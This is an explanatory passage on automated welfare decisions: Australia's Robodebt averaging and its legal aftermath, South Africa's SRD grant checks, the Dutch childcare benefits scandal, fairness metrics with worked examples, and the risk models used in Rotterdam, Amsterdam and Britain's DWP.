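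The Ombudsman's investigation was the best early chance to stop the scheme. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. A Social Services lawyer then wrote an advice that allowed averaging "as a last resort", citing no statute or case for it. The Ombudsman eventually saw the 2014 advice too, along with a false explanation that the department had since changed the plan to fix the problem. His April 2017 report accepted that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited it against their critics for the next two years.

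When recipients appealed, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sometimes set aside their debts, ruling that an average alone cannot show what someone earned in a fortnight. Human Services disagreed and should have referred these decisions to Social Services, which could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal and obtained a clearer ruling. Instead, it corrected the individual cases as directed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that the argument had worked. An agency that applies a legal ruling only to the person who won it is not following the law, and this harms the people least able to appeal.

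In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave further advice, writing in a draft that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. When a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same view as Clayton Utz. By then Amato had also brought a case, which the government conceded. On November 19 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages.

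The court's orders of November 27, 2019 recorded that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly. Probative material is evidence that tends to prove something. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reported that the government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful. Carney called the scheme "wrong in law and wrong in maths".

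Murphy stated the rule more exactly in the 2021 declarations. A debt was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government relied solely on averaged tax data, without other evidence such as proof of steady pay, to assume that the person had earned more than she reported. Averaging is therefore lawful in some cases. If payslips show that someone earned the same amount every fortnight, dividing the annual total by 26 gives the right fortnightly figure.

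By then, the government had unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised the government that it would lose a class action over the money, it promised refunds and cancelled the unpaid debts. It settled the rest of the class action for $112 million. When Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021, he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful and thought it was more likely a massive blunder.

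The Royal Commission then uncovered such evidence, and the claimants reopened the case. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, decided on June 23, 2026, Justice Beach (2026) set aside the 2021 orders and let the claimants add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which is a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. He approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, made up of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and at most $60 million for administration. It covers some relatives who became mentally ill after a death connected to a Robodebt. The Commission had learned of a number of suicides among people with alleged debts.

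About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The company that funded the litigation gets a $35 million commission out of the compensation. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the funder had appealed over its share. Payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September, Parliament passed a law exempting them from tax and income tests.

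The Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It made 57 recommendations, some of them on how to supervise automated decisions.

### Was averaging only a prompt?

Officials defended averaging as a way to get people to supply better information. On this view, the averaged figure was provisional, anyone with payslips could correct it, and the department relied on it only when people chose not to. When the Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, officials replied that averages were the best evidence available.

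A mismatch with tax records is a good reason to ask a question. If a woman was on benefits all year and declared $10,000, but her employer reported paying her $26,000, something is probably wrong, even if nobody can yet tell which fortnights she misreported. The department had used mismatches this way before 2015.

But Robodebt turned averages into debts when people did not answer its letters, and the pilots had shown that most people would not. A court will sometimes hold silence against a party who knows the facts and has received a fair question, but many Robodebt recipients had not received the letter or no longer had the records. The letters implied that a reply was compulsory, though the department had not issued them under any of its legal powers to demand information. Some people did reply, truthfully confirming online that the annual total was correct, but nobody had warned them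 that the software would then average it and bill them.

The "best available evidence" argument fails because better evidence was available. The department could have required employers to produce pay records, as it used to, but doing so in hundreds of thousands of cases would have used up the savings. Even where an employer had closed and no records survived, an annual total still couldn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The burden of proof exists for situations where even the best available evidence is too weak to prove anything.

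If the department had really used averaging only as a prompt for further inquiry, it would have written to the recipient, then asked the employer, and closed the case if neither could supply fortnightly figures. That would have cost more and let some real overpayments go. Nobody knows how many of the debts that Robodebt recovered were large enough to cover the cost of collecting them, so the loss might have been modest. Similarly, a risk model's score can justify checking a claim, but it cannot prove a debt if the check finds nothing.

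### South Africa's bank account test

Robodebt took back money that people had already received. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant raises a similar problem when people first apply. The government created the grant in 2020, during the pandemic, for working-age adults with little or no income, and it now pays R370 a month, about US$20. People apply online, and software checks their details against government databases. Commercial banks also check their accounts under contracts with the state. May (2026) investigated this arrangement for the watchdog group Open Secrets in *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system*. An applicant whose account receives more than the income limit of R624 in a month can lose the grant for that month.

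An accurate total of someone's bank deposits may not show what they have to live on, because the money might be a loan, a cousin's contribution to a funeral, or wages belonging to a relative who has no account. Deposits are better evidence than Robodebt's averages, since people with jobs tend to receive more money than people without them, but they are still weak evidence of need if nobody asks where the money came from. Government databases can also mislead, because an old entry can make someone who lost her job last year look employed. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that such checks cannot capture how people in the informal economy get by unless a person reviews the result.

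The campaigning organisations Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria held that several of the regulations were unconstitutional and invalid. He also concluded that the design of the system had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*).

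The challengers say that the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that the government rejects 99% of internal appeals, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). Both figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the second is hard to interpret without knowing what happens in an appeal. If an appeal just repeats the same data check, nearly all appeals will fail whether or not the original refusals were correct.

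The burden of proof works differently here than in Robodebt. South African applicants are asking for money, so the state may fairly expect them to show that they need it. But an applicant can meet that burden only if the agency will consider her evidence. When a deposit automatically disqualifies her, her explanation of it makes no difference, and she is refused for lack of evidence that the system had no way to receive.

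The government appealed. At the hearing on August 25, 2026, the National Treasury argued that the country could not afford to expand the grant as the High Court had ordered, which could cost up to R139 billion a year. That is a serious argument about how generous the grant should be, but it has no bearing on whether a deposit proves income. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether online applications unfairly shut out people who cannot afford a phone, and whether the government's kiosks were enough help. The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by November 25, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), and the Department of Social Development says it cannot finalise its basic income support policy until the court does.

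## Ignoring irrelevant characteristics, and how the Dutch system failed

The second requirement of a neutral decision is that it must not depend on facts the law makes irrelevant, such as a person's surname. A woman's surname is no evidence of her income, unlike a deposit in her bank account, which is at least weak evidence.

Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question. The warehouse worker's address matters when the agency checks that she worked in the state, but not when it decides whether she quit to look after her father. In British and Australian law, overlooking a relevant fact can invalidate a decision, as can relying on an irrelevant one. When an agency properly collects a fact for one question, the fact stays in its database, and officials may then misuse it for another. Dutch officials needed to know applicants' nationality to decide who qualified for childcare benefit, but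 they also used it to decide whom to suspect.

### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when an adjudicator refuses applicants because they are Turkish. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that doesn't mention the trait but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient reason. In Dutch law, a sufficient reason requires a legitimate aim and a suitable, necessary way of pursuing it. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), explains that no reason can justify a profile that directly distinguishes by race, and that courts apply the test for sufficient reason very strictly when a profile does so indirectly.

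Indirect discrimination usually happens through proxies. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination in its checks on students who claimed the grant for living away from home. Students with a migration background had been more likely to be checked. A proxy can also stand in for poverty. During the childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration treated the people who received the most in benefits as the most likely to commit fraud, a principle known as "hothor", from the Dutch for "high benefit, high risk". The highest benefits went to the families with the lowest incomes, so the administration was in effect suspecting people for being poor. The size of a payment shows how much the state could lose if the claim is wrong, but it is a poor guide to whether the claim is wrong.

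It can be hard to tell a proxy from a useful fact. Suppose claims from one postcode contain more errors than average. A dishonest childcare agency might operate there, in which case the postcode is informative. Or the postcode might only indicate where members of an ethnic minority live. An agency can separate these explanations by comparing claims within each ethnic group. Let *E* be an error in a claim, *Z* the postcode and *A* the claimant's group. If

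P(*E* | *Z*, *A*) = P(*E* | *A*),

the postcode adds nothing once the group is known, and all its predictive power came from standing in for the group. The comparison requires data on ethnicity, which many agencies don't hold. It also doesn't settle the legal question, since a postcode that predicts errors in its own right may still burden a minority more than the law allows.

### Four uses of nationality

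About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of registered childcare. A branch of the tax administration, here called the benefits office, pays it. The fullest account of how the office used nationality is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020.

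The authority began investigating after a tip in April 2017. That July the tax administration told the authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that these statements were partly false and partly incomplete. The authority eventually distinguished four uses of nationality.

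| Use of nationality | Period | The authority's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who qualified | Continuing | Lawful |
| Storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens | January 2014 to 2020 | Unlawful |
| Scoring claims in the risk model | At least March 2016 to October 2018 | Unlawful and discriminatory |
| Looking for organised fraud | 2013 to June 2019 | Unlawful and discriminatory |

Nationality mattered to entitlement only because it helped determine whether the applicant lived lawfully in the Netherlands. Dutch citizens met this condition automatically. Citizens of other EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland met it if they had registered with a Dutch municipality. Turkish citizens could rely on rules made under the EU's association agreement with Turkey, and most other foreigners needed a residence permit. Software applied these conditions and made most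 awards without human involvement. The authority accepted this because the software used only individual characteristics listed in the statute, and because applicants could object and appeal.

A Dutch citizen's second nationality was irrelevant to her eligibility, since being Dutch already met the nationality requirement. The national population register stopped recording second nationalities for Dutch citizens in January 2014, but the benefits office kept those it had already copied. In May 2018 its main system still recorded two nationalities for 1.4 million people. The office could not work out how many of them were Dutch citizens who had applied for childcare benefit.

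### What the risk model did

The benefits office had used a self-learning risk model since 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims to produce a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the applicant's home and the childcare provider. Every month the software used the scorecard to give each new application or change a score between 0 and 1. Officials then examined the 100 claims with the highest scores. The office also said that staff would in principle check every claim scoring above 0.8 and add those with the next highest scores.

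One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, including dual nationals. Being foreign raised the score, but only a combination of indicators could make it high.

The model only picked claims for officials to examine. Officials decided whether to refuse a claim, demand repayment or find that someone had committed fraud. But being picked could delay a payment, and it usually brought a letter asking for documents. Officials could not see which indicators had produced a claim's score, so they had no way to notice that nationality had contributed to it.

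The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explained why the office had used the wrong indicator. For example, a German registered in Utrecht and a Ghanaian with a residence permit meet the residence condition, while a German who has not registered anywhere and a Ghanaian without a permit fail it. The indicator raised the scores of all four. An indicator for lawful residence would have separated them correctly, but the office never built one into the model, even though it already recorded nationality and residence status to decide entitlement. Since a less intrusive and more accurate alternative existed, the authority held that the office had no objective justification for treating foreign applicants differently.

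The office removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had judged it improper. If it had still helped, the office would have kept it by the same reasoning, even though the law on who qualified would have been the same.

### What officials did without the model

Officials also used nationality in their manual work. In 2013 Dutch media reported that a criminal gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The affair strengthened political demand for tougher action against fraud. That year the tax administration set up a team to find people who organised benefit fraud. The team often focused on childcare providers.

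In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, so that staff could spot sudden increases. Nobody can establish how often the count took place, because an employee deleted the results. When the team received a tip, staff also retrieved data on all the parents connected with it, including their nationalities. They thought people from the same background were more likely to be part of an organised scheme. Between May 2018 and February 2019 the office ran 213 of these searches, all of which returned nationality because the standard template included it. The authority found no evidence that this information had ever helped a fraud investigation.

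Two searches in 2014 went further. One began after someone used an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam to file tax returns for 120 to 150 people with false deductions for charitable gifts. Staff then retrieved data on every Ghanaian national who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. Their own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse and suggested location was a likelier explanation. The other search began when two citizen numbers from an old fraud case became active again. Staff retrieved the details of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters about appearing in person.

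European human rights law requires "very weighty reasons" for a search on a single nationality, and the office had none. The authority called these two searches extremely improper, but it did not find racial discrimination. This was because nationality is a legal status and an unreliable sign of ethnic origin, and the authority could not show that the office had aimed at ethnic origin or could have foreseen an ethnic effect.

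### How a check became a ruinous debt

Unequal checks did more harm because small mistakes could lead to large debts. Parents received childcare benefit in advance, usually before anyone had checked the claim, and paid the rest of the bill themselves. If a mother could not prove that she had paid her full share, the benefits office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and she could prove payments of €9,500 in total. A proportionate rule would let her keep 95% of the benefit, or €7,600, and repay €400, but the all-or-nothing rule made her repay the full €8,000.

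That rule came from the benefits office's interpretation of the legislation, not from the risk model. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the interpretation for years. In October 2019 it changed course and held that the law allowed a proportionate reduction. The wording of the statute had not required the harsher result, and the court meant to protect parents had given the wrong answer to those who appealed and lost before then.

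In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the benefits office. The government resigned the following month. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, reported that a 2013 law had extended the word "fraud" to cover people who were at fault for not supplying information, even if they had not meant to deceive anyone. The Council of State, which also advises on bills, had recommended keeping the word for deliberate deception, but the cabinet had rejected that advice.

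The data protection authority punished only the misuse of data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for storing second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model and using it to look for organised fraud. The minister had accepted the findings and said the extra checks on foreign applicants should never have happened. The authority imposed another fine in April 2022 over the tax administration's register of suspected fraudsters, and in 2024 it placed the administration under closer supervision for five years.

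### Is selection harmless if the later decision is fair?

A small calculation shows that selection by a risk model can affect the outcome of a claim, and that people who have done nothing wrong have reason to fear it. Defenders of these models often deny this because an official still examines the claim.

Imagine 10,000 claimants, 8,000 in a larger group and 2,000 in a smaller one. In both groups, 5% of claims contain a real error. The agency checks 160 random claims from each group. The checkers find every real error in those claims, but they also wrongly penalise 10% of the innocent people they check.

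| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| **Claims checked** | 160 | 160 |
| **Real errors found** | 8 | 8 |
| **Innocent people penalised (average)** | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| **Chance that a member is penalised** | 0.29% | 1.16% |

The checkers treat everyone they check alike, yet members of the smaller group are four times as likely to be penalised, rightly or wrongly. The agency gains nothing from this, because drawing the 320 claims at random from all 10,000 would on average have found the same number of real errors (16) and wrongly penalised the same number of innocent people (about 30). About 256 of the checks would have been on the larger group and 64 on the smaller.

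The inequality would remain even if the checkers never made an error. Innocent members of the smaller group would still be four times as likely to wait for their money while they searched for old invoices, and people in the larger group who had made mistakes would be much more likely to go undetected. In the Netherlands, a small gap in the paperwork could cost a family a whole year's benefit, so even an accurate finding could be disastrous. The office's choice of whom to check helped determine which families faced that loss.

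The results of such checks are also easy to misread. After a year the agency has penalised about 23 people in each group. The penalty rate per check is the same in both groups, 14.5%, but the rate per member is four times as high in the smaller group. An analyst who treats the rate per member as a measure of how prone each group is to error will recommend even more checks on the smaller group, which will produce even more findings against it. The Dutch nationality indicator may have originated this way. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the minister said the office had included it because of what earlier checks had found. If officials had already been checking foreigners more often, those findings partly reflected the extra checks.

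Error rates can differ between groups. Newcomers might make more mistakes on a complicated Dutch form, and an agency that ignored this would find fewer errors with the same staff. But if 10% of the smaller group's claims contained errors, the 90% of its members who filled in the form correctly would face extra checks because of other people's mistakes. Such a difference is a good reason to simplify the form or offer help with it. The tax administration credited public information and a better application form with reducing errors by 2018.

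The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, found evidence of unequal selection in the Dutch case when it analysed applications from 2014 and 2018. According to a summary by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the benefits office had selected parents of non-Dutch origin considerably more often than parents of Dutch origin under several forms of supervision. The model's nationality indicator can explain only part of such a gap, because many parents of foreign origin are Dutch citizens and the model counted them as Dutch. If the office checked these parents more often too, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in other indicators that acted as proxies or in the officials' own searches. The institute measured who was selected, whereas the data protection authority had asked what the office intended or could foresee, so the two bodies could reach different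 conclusions about ethnic origin without contradicting each other. Since 2023 the institute has ruled on dozens of complaints from affected parents, involving both direct and indirect discrimination.

### Whether to stop profiling

The scandal was one reason the Dutch government set up the Staatscommissie in 2022. In May 2026 the commission called on the government to stop its existing data-driven profiling, by which it meant using data to sort people into groups and decide whom to check, and to check either everybody or a random sample instead. It argued that the law sets too few limits on profiling, that models trained on old enforcement data repeat old patterns of suspicion, and that people rarely know they have been profiled and so cannot object. Several agencies also tend to focus on the same groups at once. If the government insists on continuing, the commission wants it to prove that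 a profile has no discriminatory effect before using it, and to keep monitoring the profile afterwards.

Others would not go so far. The human rights institute's 2025 guidance treats risk profiling as lawful if an agency makes the greatest possible effort to prevent discrimination. A working group of officials, researchers and campaigners has drafted a national technical standard that would allow profiling after an independent audit and a trial in practice. The group's members disagreed about race. The majority held that an agency might in theory be able to justify an indirect racial effect. Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete replied that no agency could justify such an effect of a risk profile in practice, and that the standard should not leave the possibility open.

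Random checks also harm innocent people. With the 5% error rate and fallible checkers from the example, an agency that selects claims at random needs 2,000 checks to find 100 real errors, and it penalises 190 innocent people. If a model doubled the share of real errors among the claims selected, the agency would need 1,000 checks and would penalise 90 innocent people. If that model also spread its checks fairly between groups, banning it would hurt more innocent people than it protected.

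The commission answers that agencies often have no evidence that their models perform like this. This seriously weakens the case for profiling, because even an agency that uses a model must check some claims at random and compare the results to learn whether the model beats chance. Carolus Grütters suggested to the commission that agencies should have to use random samples unless they show that random sampling is impossible and that their selective method does not discriminate. This seems a better default than a complete ban or the present practice, in which agencies largely assess themselves, because it would put the burden of proof on the body that holds the data.

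The cabinet has postponed its response to the profiling report. In a letter to parliament dated July 2, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, wrote that the government would respond to it together with the commission's final report, which had appeared in June, but he gave no date (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Racisme en Discriminatie*, 2026).

The letter did describe work on a gap in the law. The Dutch equal treatment act does not cover most decisions that the state imposes on people, including the decision to check someone's claim. It makes an exception for racial discrimination in social security, which is why the institute could hear the parents' complaints. Heerma expects to publish a draft extending the act in the first half of 2027. His ministry is also studying how to give all public bodies access to a government-developed tool for testing whether algorithms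 discriminate. Such tests may need the same sensitive information that the benefits office misused, because an agency that doesn't know its claimants' origins cannot easily tell whether it checks people of some origins more than others.

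## Measuring whether groups are treated equally

An agency that knows its claimants' origins still has to decide what to compare. It could compare how often it checks each group, how often it checks people in each group whose claims are correct, or how often its checks of each group find an error. The same risk model can look fair on one of these measures and very unfair on another. When the groups' actual error rates differ, no useful model can make all three measures equal across groups.

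### Four criteria

Let *F* mean that a model flags a claim for checking, *E* that the claim really contains an error, and *A* the claimant's group. Four measures cover most of the debate:

- The selection rate is the share of a group's claims that the model flags, P(*F* | *A*).
- The false positive rate is the share of the group's correct claims that the model flags anyway, P(*F* | not *E*, *A*).
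- The false negative rate is the share of the group's wrong claims that the model misses, P(not *F* | *E*, *A*).
- Precision is the share of the group's flagged claims that are truly wrong, P(*E* | *F*, *A*).

Each measure becomes a fairness criterion if it must be the same for every group. Honest claimants have the most reason to care about the false positive rate, which is their chance of being checked needlessly. Equal precision means that a flag is equally strong evidence of a wrong claim in every group. If false negative rates differ, wrong claims from one group go undetected more often than those from another.

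### Why the criteria conflict

Write *p* for the share of a group's claims that contain errors, PPV for precision, and TPR for the share of wrong claims that the model flags (one minus the false negative rate). Of all the group's claims, a fraction *p* × TPR are wrong and flagged, and a fraction (1 − *p*) × FPR are correct and flagged, where FPR is the false positive rate. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV correct claims among the flagged ones for every wrong claim. So

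(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different shares of wrong claims (*p*), their false positive rates must differ. For example, a model might assess 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, catch 60% of the wrong claims in both, and be right half the time when it flags a claim.

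| | Group with 20% wrong claims | Group with 10% wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong claims flagged** | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 |
| **Correct claims flagged** | 120 of 800 | 60 of 900 |
| **Precision** | 50% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | 15% | 6.7% |
| **Selection rate** | 24% | 12% |

Someone with a correct claim is more than twice as likely to be checked if they belong to the group with more errors. The agency could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 75 more correct claims in the other group, but precision there would drop to 31% and nobody would be better off. It could instead flag fewer people in the group with more errors, but it would miss more of that group's wrong claims.

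The three error measures can all match only if both groups have the same share of incorrect claims, if the model never flags a correct claim, or if it catches no incorrect ones. When the groups' shares of incorrect claims differ, even a perfect model would flag the groups at different rates. The same is true when officials pick files by hand.

### Recorded errors and real ones

All these measures except the selection rate depend on knowing which claims were wrong, but agencies know only what their checkers recorded. Checking one group more heavily inflates the number of errors on record for that group, as the Dutch childcare case showed. Biased findings can also make an unfair model look accurate.

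Suppose a model flags 100 claims from each of two groups, and 30 in each group contain errors. Checkers find all of these, but they also wrongly find errors in 10% of the correct claims in the first group and 30% in the second. They therefore record 37 errors in the first group and 51 in the second. An analyst who trusts the records will conclude that the model is more precise for the second group, and may recommend flagging more of its members. The records also show 14 fewer false positives in the second group, because the checkers wrongly faulted 14 more people there.

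False negatives are harder still to count, because nobody examines the claims a model doesn't flag unless the agency checks some of them at random. Selection rates avoid these problems because calculating them requires only a list of flagged claims. But a gap in selection rates doesn't show whether the gap is justified.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a risk model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year it selected those with the highest scores, about 1,000 people on average, for investigation. Some had to produce bank statements, and others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the system in 2023 after the city handed over the model and its code. The city had refused to release the training data but accidentally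 left real records in the code of a file it sent.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists first compared how often people in different groups scored in the top 10%. They then ran a counterfactual test. For gender, they made one copy of the data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, changed nothing else, and scored both.

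The two methods could give quite different answers. Parents appeared among the high scorers 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers, but giving everyone one child produced a figure of only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other facts that tend to accompany parenthood. Gender showed the opposite pattern. Changing gender alone produced a difference of almost 0.02, but women's average scores were only 0.01 higher than men's in the real data because other characteristics raised men's scores.

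Language mattered more. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when the journalists listed everyone as speaking poor Dutch as when they listed everyone as speaking good Dutch. It was over five times as likely to flag a made-up profile of a migrant mother as one of a single Dutch man.

Because the city withheld the results of past investigations, Lighthouse Reports could not calculate false positive rates or precision for any group. Its tests therefore can't show whether flags against women were mistaken more often than flags against men. The language result is still damaging. Dutch law requires welfare recipients to learn some Dutch, so language skills are relevant to that condition, but they are not evidence that a recipient hid income. A system whose answer changes when only language skills change fails the second requirement of a neutral decision.

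The model was also weak. The city's own evaluation rated it 50% better than random selection. When the city investigated people at random, about 21% had broken a rule, deliberately or not. If the 50% means that flagged people were that much more likely to have broken a rule, about 32% of them had, and about two in three were investigated despite having broken none. Age influenced the score more than any other input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have included about 880. Past investigations had also followed anonymous tips and themed campaigns, such as checks on all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, so the model may have learned to flag the kinds of people the city used to suspect.

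Rotterdam's code included a script for testing whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that staff had not used it. The city suspended the model in 2021, saying that other internal assessments had found bias it could not remove.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications and sent the suspicious ones to an investigator. It used 15 inputs, none of them a protected trait, and a type of algorithm that lets people see how a score is calculated. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants, find more errors among those it did investigate, and treat groups more fairly than its staff did.

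When Lighthouse Reports examined the model for a 2025 investigation, privacy law kept it from seeing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. (The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, so small differences deserve caution.) The original model produced these figures:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection rate** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
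| **False positive rate** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Precision** | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse in every row except precision, which was lower for Dutch applicants, meaning that flags against them were more often wrong. The figures imply that staff had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. With rates that far apart, no adjustment could have equalised all four rows. The labels were also doubtful because, as the city admitted, deciding what was "investigation worthy" involved subjective interpretation.

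The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It rejected precision as too focused on efficiency. Its chosen measure resembles the false positive rate but divides by everyone in the group, including people whose claims are wrong. Suppose an agency wrongly flags 90 people in each of the two groups of 1,000 described earlier. The shares are equal at 9%, but someone whose claim is correct has an 11.3% risk of being flagged in the group with more errors and a 10% risk in the other.

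In a first trial, the model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city's staff were also biased. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, but apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

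To correct the model, the city changed how much each training example counted. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse for the other applications. The gap in wrongful flags almost vanished, but the gap in precision grew, as the formula would suggest. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

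The city then used the corrected model on all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August 2023, while the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register gives April to July. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to flag Dutch applicants wrongly than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men. It also led to more investigations than the old process but was barely better at picking applications that deserved one. The city dropped it in November 2023.

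Raising the score needed for a flag would have reduced the number of investigations, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Chance may have played some part, since the pilot lasted only a few months. Whatever the cause, Amsterdam had equalised its chosen measure on old applications, and because it kept measuring, it found that the equality didn't hold on new ones. An agency that tests a model only before launch can't know whether the model is still fair.

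### Britain's Universal Credit models

The DWP's Advances model, which scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, has been in use since 2022. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024, obtained by the Public Law Project, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department first published a detailed analysis in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred their requests to an official and by precision, the share of those referrals in which the official then refused payment. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means a group had the same rate as its comparison group.

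| Group (comparison group) | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|
| **Aged 16–24 (aged 35–44)** | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| **Aged 55–65 (aged 35–44)** | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| **Non-UK nationals (UK nationals)** | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| **Couples (single claimants)** | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| **Reported an illness (did not)** | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers a result good if the two ratios move in the same direction. The model passed this test for young people, couples and people who reported an illness, but not for older people and non-UK nationals. The department said it would retrain the model, but concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using it.

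This test is too easy to pass. The model referred couples a little less often than single people, but its referrals of couples were right only about a quarter as often. The department counts this as a success because both ratios are below 1, even though officials approved a much larger share of the couples they checked than of the single people. The nationality figures show the conflict between criteria. Precision, the share of referrals that were right, was nearly equal for UK and non-UK nationals. But because the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, their requests also ended in a needless check at least 2.27 times as often. The department published no false positive rates by group.

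It also could not measure most of the traits that British law protects, because too few of the claimants it referred had answered its optional equality questions. Age was the only protected characteristic in the analysis. Officials are not told whether the model picked a request, which should limit the model's influence on them, but any prejudice of their own would still affect which referrals count as correct.

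The harm from each check seems modest, since payments for approved requests that the model had flagged typically arrived one day late. The direct benefit is modest too. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's most senior official put the saving at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. The official said wider improvements in controls had prevented much more fraud.

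The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model this August. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) accepts the department's assurance, partly on classified evidence, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and concludes that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. But proxies can produce a gap even if the model doesn't use nationality, and the published ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals as a whole still needs an explanation. Separate figures for EU citizens would help settle whether they face a higher risk.

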